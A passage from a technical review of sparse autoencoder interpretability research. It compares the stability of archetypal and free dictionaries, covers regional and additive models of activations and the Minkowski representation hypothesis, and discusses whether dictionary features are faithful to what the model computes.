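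Part of the disagreement may come from atoms that are rarely or never active. In *Position*, the rarest TopK features had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, versus 0.96 for the most frequent ones, and the ReLU SAE had many more rare features. *Position* also compares the SAE types using the settings that gave each type its highest agreement.

Later measurements mostly support Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, with about 60 active atoms per token, 81% of ReLU features recurred in nearly every run, but only 52% of TopK features did. However, the ReLU SAE captured less of the variance (83% against 89%). Fel and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs more stable but worse at reconstruction on DINOv2. This matters for archetypal SAEs because they are usually compared with a free TopK dictionary, one of the less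 stable types.

### The case for archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues compared six methods on DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms each, and measured stability across four runs. A lower OOD score means the atoms lie closer to real activations.

| Method | Stability | OOD score | R² (%) | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 0.451 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.551 | 89.5 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 0.551 | 89.9 | 128.0 |
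| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.430 | 67.4 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 0.087 | 55.5 | 6.7 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 0.060 | 89.3 | 5.9 |

RA-SAE looks clearly best overall. It reconstructs almost as well as the best free SAEs, is about as stable as the two older methods, and has the atoms closest to real activations.

However, the table does not show that closeness to data causes stability. Semi-NMF is as stable as RA-SAE, even though its atoms are unconstrained and its OOD score of 0.43 is nearly as bad as that of the ReLU SAE. Its stability must come from something other than the position of its atoms, possibly from its initialization, since Ding and colleagues start semi-NMF from a k-means solution.

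The stable rank needs care as well. Fel and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a well-organized dictionary, but atoms can get a low stable rank just by sharing a common component. Take m atoms of length one whose average pairwise cosine is c. Their total squared length is m. The part that lies along the strongest direction is at least

||(d₁ + … + dₘ)/√m||² = 1 + (m − 1)c

so the stable rank is at most m / (1 + (m − 1)c). For a large dictionary, this is about 1/c. An average cosine of only 0.17 therefore forces the stable rank below 6, whatever else the atoms represent.

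Activations often share a component because their average is some distance from the origin. Brzozowski and Chung ran k-means on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits and found an average cosine of 0.298 between the cluster averages. A dictionary of 2,000 atoms with the same average cosine has a stable rank of at most 3.4. Subtracting the mean activation brought the average cosine to almost exactly zero.

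The same offset would also artificially improve another of the paper's scores, negative interference, which rises when atoms that are active together point in opposing directions. If all atoms point partly in the same direction, few can oppose each other. RA-SAE scored 0.012 and the TopK SAE 135.7.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the published results. The standardization that Fel and colleagues describe would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung checked the public notebook and code library and found no centring or standardization in either. If the published numbers came from that code, the stability scores are inflated too, because two unrelated dictionaries whose atoms all point partly towards the mean would still get an average cosine of about 0.3.

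### What happens without the shared start

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs from different starting points converge.

The usual test varies the starting weights and keeps the order of the data fixed. Paulo and Belrose did this, and so did *Position*. The archetypal experiments varied the order of the data and the encoder's starting weights, but the dictionaries shared a k-means start, so the distance between any two was exactly zero before training. The free SAEs started from different random atoms.

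Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the starting point. They used Fel and colleagues' published example, which trains on DINOv2 activations from rabbit pictures, and repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160m. They centred all activations, trained for 20 epochs and compared pairs of runs.

| Method | Starting atoms | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
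|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free TopK SAE | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE | k-means | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal SAE, constraint off | k-means | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Free TopK SAE | k-means | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The archetypal SAE was more stable across runs than a free SAE with a random start, as Fel and colleagues had reported. But a free SAE that started from the k-means averages was more stable still, and it reconstructed the activations better. On DINOv2, the distance between its runs was less than a third of the distance between archetypal runs. The shared start is therefore enough to explain the archetypal SAE's advantage, and adding the constraint pushed the runs further apart.

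The last two rows are identical because they describe the same model. Turning off the constraint leaves a free dictionary that starts at the k-means averages. Their agreement therefore confirms that the code works but isn't a second piece of evidence.

On the language model Pythia, the archetypal SAE left 24% of the variance in activations unexplained, compared with 6% for the free SAE. Fel and colleagues found the two nearly tied on DINOv2. The value of delta could be partly responsible for the larger gap on Pythia, since Brzozowski and Chung kept the settings of the published example, and the same delta allows less movement when activations are longer.

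Their archetypal runs also agreed with each other less than the original ones did. The original stability of 0.927 corresponds to a distance of 0.073, while they measured a distance of 0.243. For the free TopK SAE, the two papers report similar distances, 0.458 and 0.433. Centring could explain this pattern, because removing a common offset lowers the apparent agreement most for atoms that stay close to the data. But the original experiment also used far more images, so this comparison can't show whether centring is the cause.

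To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 50 million tokens from Pythia-160m and tracked the distance between runs during training. This time they used the nearest-neighbour distance, which takes less compute. Free SAEs with random starts ended about 0.17 apart. The archetypal SAEs started with random averaging weights and corrections, which put the runs about 0.88 apart, roughly the distance expected between random directions. These runs also converged, but only to about 0.35.

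Both archetypal runs used the same reference points, which helped make their dictionaries similar. Repeating the whole procedure from scratch would include running k-means again, which might produce different reference points.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that the constraint makes separate runs learn more similar dictionaries, but weaker evidence that it makes them learn less similar ones. After centring, the hull excludes almost no directions, so the slower convergence probably comes more from how the averaging weights train than from the excluded directions. The random start may also have been poor. Spreading the weights evenly over 4,096 centred averages makes the averages nearly cancel, which would leave atoms that are little more than their random corrections. 50 million tokens is also a short run, given how strongly Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement between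 runs depends on the amount of data.

Archetypal runs with a shared start can evidently still separate, since they reached a distance of 0.170 in the 20-epoch experiment. Brzozowski and Chung describe the distance between such runs as flat at zero throughout the 50-million-token experiment on the same model, and suggest that delta limits how far they can separate. But delta only limits an atom's distance from the hull, and an atom can still move a long way inside it. The two experiments used different texts and distance measures, so their results don't contradict each other outright.

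Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that they tested only one class of images and one layer of one language model, and that they didn't search over settings. The constraint might help elsewhere. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026, so the only direct test of stabilization in archetypal SAEs had a negative result.

### Is a fixed start a legitimate solution?

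A shared start is good engineering for some purposes. A team that retrains a dictionary on slightly newer data would like atom 2,040 to keep its meaning, so that nobody has to relabel everything. Starting from a published set of atoms is an easy way to get this, and judging by the Hungarian distances above, a free SAE with a k-means start preserves the atoms better than an archetypal SAE does.

Agreement between runs that share a starting point is much weaker evidence that the features are real than agreement between runs that start independently. In the extreme case, two runs with all the same starting weights and the same data order have a stability of 1, regardless of how good their atoms are.

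Gemma Scope is a large public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Another group reported good matches between the features of its SAEs on neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

Atoms can also stay near their random starting directions throughout training without much visible harm. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues noticed that reconstruction error levels off early, while the atoms are still near where they started. They then trained SAEs whose atoms had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs explained only about 6% less variance than unrestricted ones, and their features were just as easy for a language model to describe. If two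 such runs shared a start and moved away from it in unrelated directions, their atoms would still have an average cosine of at least about 0.64. That would look like moderate stability, but nearly all of it would come from the shared random start.

K-means is a better case than a random seed, because the averages come from the data. If two teams collected their own activations, ran k-means separately and still got the same dictionary, their agreement would be real evidence about the model, even though neither team used a random start for the SAE. The whole procedure would have to be stable, including k-means, which can settle on different clusters from different starts. (Rumbelow's exemplar method needs no starting atoms, but it depends on the order in which the activations arrive.) The published comparisons of archetypal SAEs hold the reference points fixed, so they don't test whether separately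 computed reference points would lead to the same dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained free SAEs from different starts on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features collapsed. Agreement between independent runs can therefore distinguish a trained network from an untrained one in a case where automatic descriptions can't. Dictionaries that share a start might well agree on the untrained network too, and their agreement would then not distinguish trained from untrained networks.

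### Unstable features in shared subspaces

A feature that fails to reappear after retraining may be an accident of one run, or it may be one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

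About 52% of the atoms were stable and 10% were unstable. Unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable atoms, and they responded more often to spelling than to meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable atoms and 11% of those of stable atoms.

The unstable atoms also had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of atoms from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable atoms still did considerably more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions.

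Unstable atoms rarely reappeared individually, but those from different runs spanned much the same subspace. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms accounted for another run's unstable atoms almost as well as for its own. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane's estimated location was more consistent across runs than chance would predict.

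In GPT-2, the unstable atoms cover a region whose effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. That is lower than the 80% for stable atoms but far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Agreement on such a large region is much less informative than agreement on individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues present the finding as evidence for one cause of instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

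If this account is right, a constraint or a fixed start can make the unstable atoms repeat by leading each run to the same directions in the plane, but those directions would be no more correct than the alternatives. More training may not remove the instability. In runs of up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable atoms fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Stability without anchoring

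Gerasimov and colleagues also used the stable atoms to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the atoms from several independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the ones that reappeared most often. They then initialized a new SAE with these atoms and trained it briefly. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK SAE and captured nearly as much of the variance.

This starting point is also chosen, but independent runs had already found its atoms, which can't be said of k-means averages. It requires training several SAEs first. Further training also made some of the atoms less likely to reappear, so unstable directions seem to be somewhat useful for reconstruction.

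Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a method that needs only one run. Ordinary training lets a feature's encoder vector e and its atom d drift apart, and in many SAEs a sizeable group of features ends up with the two almost at right angles. Aligned training requires

e · d = 1

for every feature. If an activation is exactly t times the atom, the encoder then gives it a weight of t (leaving its offset aside), and the decoder returns t times the atom, which is the right answer. To enforce the rule, the program trains an unrestricted vector a and computes

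e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ||d||²) d

which adds just enough of the atom to make the product 1. The atom itself can point anywhere.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 atoms and k = 20, aligned SAEs from different seeds were closer to each other than ordinary TopK SAEs were throughout training. The aligned SAEs also reconstructed activations better in most comparisons. Some of the gain in stability may come from having fewer atoms that are never active. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 atoms, about 20% were never active, and aligned training reduced that share to almost zero. Atoms that stay near their random starting points wouldn't be expected to match atoms in another run, so having fewer of them raises the average similarity even if the other atoms are no more stable. Brzozowski and Chung tested two language models, and nobody else has reported a replication.

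Researchers can also predict which atoms would survive retraining without changing the dictionary. Lim and colleagues did this with six statistics from a single run, such as how often an atom is active and how close its ten nearest atoms are. Given one stable and one unstable atom from Pythia-70m, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency alone. Closeness to other atoms was the best single predictor, at 82%, with closer atoms more likely to be stable. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated atoms to be more stable because every run would have to find them.

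Matched atoms were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the second-best matches were not. This suggests that atoms in crowded regions were not just matching neighbours of their true counterparts, which would have made the measure of crowding misleading. The classifier also worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it was right 77% of the time after rescaling the statistics, but did worse than guessing without rescaling.

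## How real activations are arranged

Averages of activations make good dictionary atoms if activations cluster around typical cases, but poor ones if each activation is a sum of unrelated parts. Researchers have tried to measure which arrangement better describes real activations.

SAEs are based on the additive picture, in which a concept is a direction and a longer step along it means more of that concept. The regional picture instead treats a concept as a region where related activations gather, such as those for rabbits. The average of those activations is the best single summary of them, and moving far outside the region leads to activations that the network never produces.

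The choice of SAE encoder implies an assumption about how activations are arranged. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the region of activation space where each atom is active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU atom, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the atom can pick out a concept cleanly only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK atom is active only where it is among the k strongest, which makes its region a wedge, so concepts have to differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of atoms for every activation, although some concepts may need one dimension and others many. On artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs failed where no flat boundary could separate a cluster, and TopK SAEs had large errors on clusters with more than k dimensions.

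Hindupur and colleagues propose SpaDE, an encoder for the regional picture. It measures the squared distance from an activation to each of a set of learned prototypes, then turns the distances into non-negative weights that sum to one, so an atom is active when the activation is near its prototype. An archetypal SAE builds its atoms from typical places in activation space, but its TopK encoder still treats them as directions. Ignoring offsets, doubling an activation doubles the weights and leaves the same atoms active.

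### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues derived testable predictions from the additive picture. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K of M fixed directions. They prove that if the features occur in all combinations, no dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K atoms per activation. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms would need at least 2K of them for some activations.

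Real dictionaries are approximate and too small to hold every feature, so the theorem behind the persistence test matters more. It guarantees that a well-trained small dictionary finds any feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. It also requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be found grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size.

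The theory predicts that features will persist across dictionary sizes, and about 70% of a small dictionary's features did. It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both texts, and that a large enough dictionary will contain both general features and their special cases.

To test the first of these, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between any two dictionaries, 26% to 59% of the features matched at a cosine of 0.7. PCA directions mostly didn't match at all, and never more than 15% did. PCA is a weak baseline, though, because its directions have to be at right angles, and K-means centres would have been a stronger one.

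Peng and colleagues tested the prediction about general and special features on letter prefixes, cities and biological species. On average, features at every level of these hierarchies were easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries, with about 65,000 and 131,000 atoms. The feature for words starting with "a" was present in the smallest dictionary, faded in medium ones and returned in the largest. A medium dictionary instead had atoms that combined features, such as 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, which they call molecules. The dip in the medium dictionaries disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many atoms per text as the largest, so a tight limit on active atoms seems to have caused it.

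A molecule resembles an average of activations, like the "labrador" atom earlier. Anchoring should therefore do little harm where a free dictionary learns molecules anyway, and more where the free dictionary has enough capacity to split them into their parts.

SAE dictionaries also kept their broad features as they grew, whereas k-means clusters only got smaller. K-means clusters shrink on any data as more are added, so this comparison shows that an SAE can find broad features but doesn't rule out that the activations form regions. The experiments cover only two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Peng and colleagues leave the internal layers of text-generating models for later work.

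### Regions in language models

K-means with one active cluster is the simplest version of the regional picture, because it replaces each activation with the average of its group. On two layers of Pythia-70m, with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, it captures 72% to 87% of the variance. Better SAEs, with many active atoms, often capture more than 90%. On GPT-2, k-means captured about 87% and an SAE with 32 active atoms captured about 95%.

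These figures look like support for regions, but a cloud without any clusters can produce them too. Suppose activations followed a normal distribution with equal variance in all 512 of Pythia-70m's dimensions. Information theory then limits what 16,384 points can capture to

1 − 16,384^(−2/512) ≈ 4%

of the variance. If all the variance lay in ten dimensions, the limit would be 86%. The k-means result therefore rules out an evenly spread cloud, but it can't distinguish clusters from variance that is concentrated in a few dimensions.

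Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a richer model of regions called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Each region k has a centre μₖ and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. An activation that belongs to the region is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where z says how the activation differs from the centre. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The model also gives each activation aᵢ a probability rᵢₖ of belonging to region k.

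Although MFA has no anchoring rule, its centres obey one. At an optimum, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to μₖ is zero, which gives

μₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖaᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢₖ

so each centre is a weighted average of activations. The directions in Wₖ remain free. MFA thus uses averages for the typical case and signed directions for departures from it.

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each, from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama 3.1 8B. Some regions were narrow. One covered the word "National", and its directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Other regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000. So how well regions match concepts may depend on the model.

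One concept can also take up several regions. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, but all three did in only 20%. Anger and surprise, for example, could have separate centres within a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the parts of an MFA correspond to information that the model uses. One benchmark involves changing a single attribute of a place, such as its continent, inside the model. On Gemma, MFA scored 86% for continents, compared with 72% for an SAE. Using only the MFA's centres also gave 86%. In a multiple-choice task where the model has to track the position of the right answer, using only the centres reduced the score from 80% to 39%. A centre can evidently carry a broad fact about a place, but not every variable the model needs.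 The comparison with SAEs may favour MFA, because they trained the MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples and took the SAE scores from earlier work.

The centres were also good targets for steering, which means changing an activation to change what the model writes. On Gemma, moving activations towards a centre scored about twice as high as adding an SAE feature, judged by relevance to the concept and fluency. It was also better on Llama in most settings. Naming the concept in the prompt did better than either method.

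### An archetypal dictionary of DINOv2

Fel and colleagues' *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses an archetypal dictionary to study a whole vision model, DINOv2, and then proposes a different geometry. The version they studied turns an image into 261 tokens, 256 for patches and five that can carry information about the whole image. With eight of its 32,000 atoms active per token, the dictionary captured more than 88% of the variance.

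The study began with the additive picture, in which atoms should be nearly at right angles so that features interfere little. It compared the dictionary with random directions and with 32,000 directions that an algorithm had spread as evenly as it could, until no two had a cosine above 0.066. More of the dictionary's atoms were similar to each other than in either comparison set, and some pairs were nearly opposite, such as the atoms for white and black shirts. The dictionary's atoms were also concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

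Three atoms, which encoded whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image, were active across the entire dataset. Such constant activity is hard to reconcile with a strictly sparse code. The atoms most important for a given task, such as outlining objects, were more similar to each other than random atoms were. Some of this similarity comes from how the atoms were selected, because atoms that all align with one task's weights must also align somewhat with each other.

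Other measurements, made without the dictionary, show that the patches of a single image form a connected, low-dimensional cloud, even after position information is removed. They also show that position information takes up many dimensions in early layers but only two in the last ones.

### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

To explain these observations, Fel and colleagues propose that the archetypes come in groups, called tiles. An activation uses only a few tiles, and each of them contributes one convex combination of its archetypes:

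x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here i runs over the active tiles and j over the archetypes in tile i, and the weights sum to one within each tile. A rabbit patch might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of positions that is mostly left and a mixture of depths that is mostly foreground. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum of two sets, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other.

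The motivation comes from attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information. An attention head computes one value vector for each token and outputs a convex combination of these vectors, a point in their convex hull. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results, so its output is a sum of convex combinations. DINOv2's training may also favour mixtures of landmarks, because it scores tokens against 128,000 learned prototypes.

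The argument is correct for the output of one attention layer, but it applies less well to the activations that a dictionary describes. The network computes new value vectors for every image, so the corners of these hulls move, while the archetypes in the hypothesis are fixed. An activation also includes contributions from earlier layers and from layers that don't average anything. The argument would also hold for an untrained network, whose hulls need not correspond to concepts.

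Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, all of which they call preliminary. The first compares routes between two tokens. Points on a straight line soon lie far from any real token, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close, almost by construction. The straight-line result is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a sum of convex sets is convex and so contains the line between any two of its points. The hypothesis fits this result only if the two tokens use different tiles or if real tokens leave much of the set empty.

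The second piece of evidence is that archetypal analysis, the single-tile case of the hypothesis, needed as few as ten archetypes to reconstruct an image's tokens better than an SAE. But the archetypes were specific to that image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, and PCA finds the best such space, so nine principal components would reconstruct the tokens at least as well. The result confirms that an image's tokens vary along few dimensions, but it isn't evidence that they are convex mixtures.

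Finally, archetypes fell into groups that were active together, which tiles would produce. But objects and backgrounds that often appear in the same image could also produce such groups.

Even if the hypothesis is true, one layer's activations aren't enough to identify the tiles. For example, a rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, but also the sum of two shorter horizontal segments and the vertical one. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

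### Did the anchored dictionary shape the findings?

Fel and colleagues write that their conclusions depend on their dictionary, probes and datasets. This caveat matters most for the similarity between atoms, because neither of their two reference sets is an unconstrained SAE trained on the same tokens.

Using random directions as a stand-in for a dictionary before training suits a free SAE, but an archetypal SAE starts from averages of activations, which already share the data's uneven spread. On DINOv2, RA-SAE also had a far lower stable rank than a free TopK SAE, meaning its atoms were concentrated in fewer directions. A free dictionary might therefore have looked much more like the additive picture.

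The limit of eight active atoms could also have contributed. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the median cosine between atoms for letter prefixes fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the dictionary grew from about 32,000 to 131,000 atoms and the number of active atoms rose from 64 to 128. If some of DINOv2's atoms are molecules, they would resemble each other because they share an ingredient.

The opposite pairs are weaker evidence of distortion, since Dorrell's theory also predicts them for free dictionaries. The measurements of position and of single images don't depend on the dictionary. Most of the evidence for the Minkowski hypothesis comes from such measurements, so its weaknesses have little to do with anchoring. Training a free SAE of the same size on the same tokens would settle most of the remaining questions.

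### Why a sum of mixtures is not one mixture

Suppose one tile has the archetypes (1, 0) and (3, 0), for a little and a lot of tree, and another has (0, 1) and (0, 3), for a little and a lot of sidewalk. Adding a point from each tile gives an activation, and these activations fill a square with corners (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3). A single hull can therefore describe them all. But its corners are combinations such as "much tree, little sidewalk". The archetype (3, 0) lies outside the square, so no average of activations can equal it, as with pure tree in the earlier example.

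Five independent tiles with four archetypes each have 20 archetypes in total, but their sum has 4⁵ = 1,024 corners. Archetypal analysis with one hull would need all 1,024 corners to represent the sum exactly, and each corner would stand for a combination of five archetypes, one from each tile.

Centring the data makes the pure tree direction reachable again, although it then represents more tree than usual. Unlike archetypal analysis, which is limited to one mixture, an archetypal SAE can also add several atoms. On centred data it could represent a sum of tiles, but its design doesn't indicate which atoms belong to the same tile.

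Methods that assume each activation comes from one region of a mixture can fail badly when activations are sums. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, generated artificial activations by adding points from a few circles, spheres and similar shapes. MFA recovered 38% of the variance in the shapes' contributions. Its weights express uncertainty about which one region produced an activation, so they can't represent two regions being present together. When Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces MFA had learned but added their contributions, they recovered 88%. A TopK SAE recovered only 53% because it split each shape among several atoms.

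### Concepts as curves and surfaces

Many concepts vary continuously, and a single direction or a single typical case describes them poorly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in a day, an age, a temperature or a colour. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, with similar values next to each other. Moving an activation from the centre of the Wednesday activations to the centre of the Thursday ones changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

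Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, each from one of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the ordinary sparse sum. An SAE can represent a curved manifold in two ways, which they call capture and tiling. In capture, a small group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold, and the atoms are active together everywhere on it. In tiling, each atom covers one stretch of the manifold. The SAEs they examined did some of both, with redundant atoms and no clear group for each concept. They suggest that this helps explain why dictionaries are unstable, because a circle can be cut into stretches in many equally good ways.

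Anchoring works well for tiling, where each atom covers a small part of a shape. The average of points spread evenly over a 30-degree arc lies inside the circle by only about 1% of the radius, so an anchored atom can describe that arc accurately. Twelve such atoms would cover the circle, but the dictionary wouldn't show that they belong to one concept.

*Structuring Sparsity* uses blocks of several directions as its units instead. A block-sparse featurizer keeps the k blocks with the largest total weight and allows the weights within each block to be positive or negative. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, earlier work had found separate neurons and SAE atoms for curves at different angles, but one block covered all the angles. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available.

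Fel and colleagues also compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from identifying active blocks instead of individual atoms. Identifying 24 active atoms out of 32,768 takes about 281 bits, while identifying 8 active blocks of three atoms out of 10,923 takes about 92. Blocks with two to four dimensions gave the shortest total descriptions of DINOv3's activations. The method doesn't require the directions in a block to stay close to the data, although Thomas Fel and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who worked on it, also helped develop archetypal SAEs, which do have that constraint.

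Peng and colleagues reply that manifolds are compatible with ordinary directions. If the weights of a few atoms vary together, the activations form a curve or surface even when the atoms are unrelated. In their dictionaries, small sets of features reproduced the arrangement of dates and colour codes. The two sides disagree about what counts as one feature, but both treat an activation as a sum of a few parts.

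## Whether the features match what the model computes

How activations are arranged doesn't show which parts of them a model uses. Supporters of anchoring argue that an atom far from real activations may not engage any mechanism in the model, so intervening on it would reveal little. Experiments that change features inside a model give this argument only limited support, because an atom can have no effect even if it matches real activations perfectly, and atoms close to random directions can be surprisingly effective.

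### Three meanings of faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithful" in at least three ways. It can mean that a dictionary reconstructs activations accurately, which R² measures. It can mean that the model makes much the same predictions when it continues from the reconstruction instead of the original activation. It can also mean that individual features are causal, so that changing the weight of a "France" feature changes what the model writes about France and little else.

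Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same output, because the rest of the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, therefore measure the output directly. They first collect the pool of atoms that a sample of text uses. Leaving aside margins for sampling error, they prove that

R(M) ≤ R(G) + ε + Δη

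where R(M) is the original model's average prediction loss and R(G) is its loss when it runs on reconstructions from the pool. The reconstruction changes the loss by ε on average, η is the share of new inputs that need an atom outside the pool, and Δ is the most the loss could change on one input.

The bound counts as informative here if it is lower than the loss from guessing every word with equal probability, which is a lenient test. The bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all met it. On Llama, later layers gave tighter bounds, partly because the rest of the model amplified reconstruction errors less.

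Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their guarantee doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual features, and no test based only on the reconstruction could establish either. In the four-point example, the activation T = (6, 4) can be rebuilt exactly from the free atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 6 and 4, or from the anchored atoms (7.5, 2.5) and (1, 3), with weights of 0.7 and 0.75. The model produces the same output either way. But removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), while removing (7.5, 2.5) leaves (0.75, 2.25), and the model may respond to these quite differently. Finding out which dictionary divides the activation as the model does requires intervening on the atoms.

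### The argument about dormant pathways

Fel and colleagues claim that directions unrelated to the data may fail to activate meaningful mechanisms, and they cite *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) in support. That paper describes a somewhat different problem, in which the intervention does have an effect. It shows that an intervention can change a model's behaviour as if it had changed a feature, when it has really activated a dormant pathway that the model wasn't using.

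Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, but the rest of the model ignores it and gets the sentiment from somewhere else. The second is 0 for all real text, but the model would write more negatively if it fell below zero. Consider the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The positive review, (1, 0), has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the negative review, (−1, 0), has a component of −1/√2. To give the positive review the negative review's component, we subtract √2 times v, which produces (0, −1). The model now writes more negatively, so v looks like the direction for sentiment, but the edit worked only by changing the second entry, which never varies in real text.

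Anchoring would help here, because every real activation lies on the horizontal axis, so no average of them points along v. But (1, 0) is a real activation, and an atom there would have no effect because the model does not use the first entry. So an atom can match the data exactly without affecting what the model computes.

The hull constraint would also give less protection in a real model, because the dormant entry would probably vary a little and the hull of centred data could then contain a short vector along v. A rule that each atom must point in nearly the same direction as a real activation would still exclude v, which is about 45 degrees from the nearest activation.

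Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that such interventions are useless, and they discuss what further evidence would show that a direction is faithful. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their argument.

### Where an intervention lands

Intervening with an atom can move an activation away from the data even if the atom itself lies close to the data. Steering usually adds a multiple of the atom to the current activation. In the triangle example, adding Q to P gave (4, 4), which lies outside the triangle and is longer than any of the three activations.

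The same happens in high dimensions. Let x be an activation and d an atom of the same length at right angles to it. Adding t times d to x has these effects:

| t | Cosine with x | Cosine with d | Length relative to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.16 |

These numbers are the same for anchored and free atoms. A small edit stays close to x whatever the atom is, and at t = 1 the result is 45 degrees from both x and d. Only a strong edit makes the result point nearly along the atom, and an atom that resembles a real activation could help there. The result is still more than three times too long, although many language models rescale activations before each layer, which reduces the effect of length. So if anchoring makes steering more realistic, the benefit should appear mainly at high strengths.

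Anchoring has a clearer advantage when one removes an atom from a reconstruction. The remainder is still a sum of anchored atoms with non-negative weights, so it stays in the conic hull of the data. With free atoms the remainder can fall outside the hull, as the vector (0, 4) left over from T falls outside the wedge of the four points. However, if the data are centred, the guarantee for anchored atoms usually rules nothing out.

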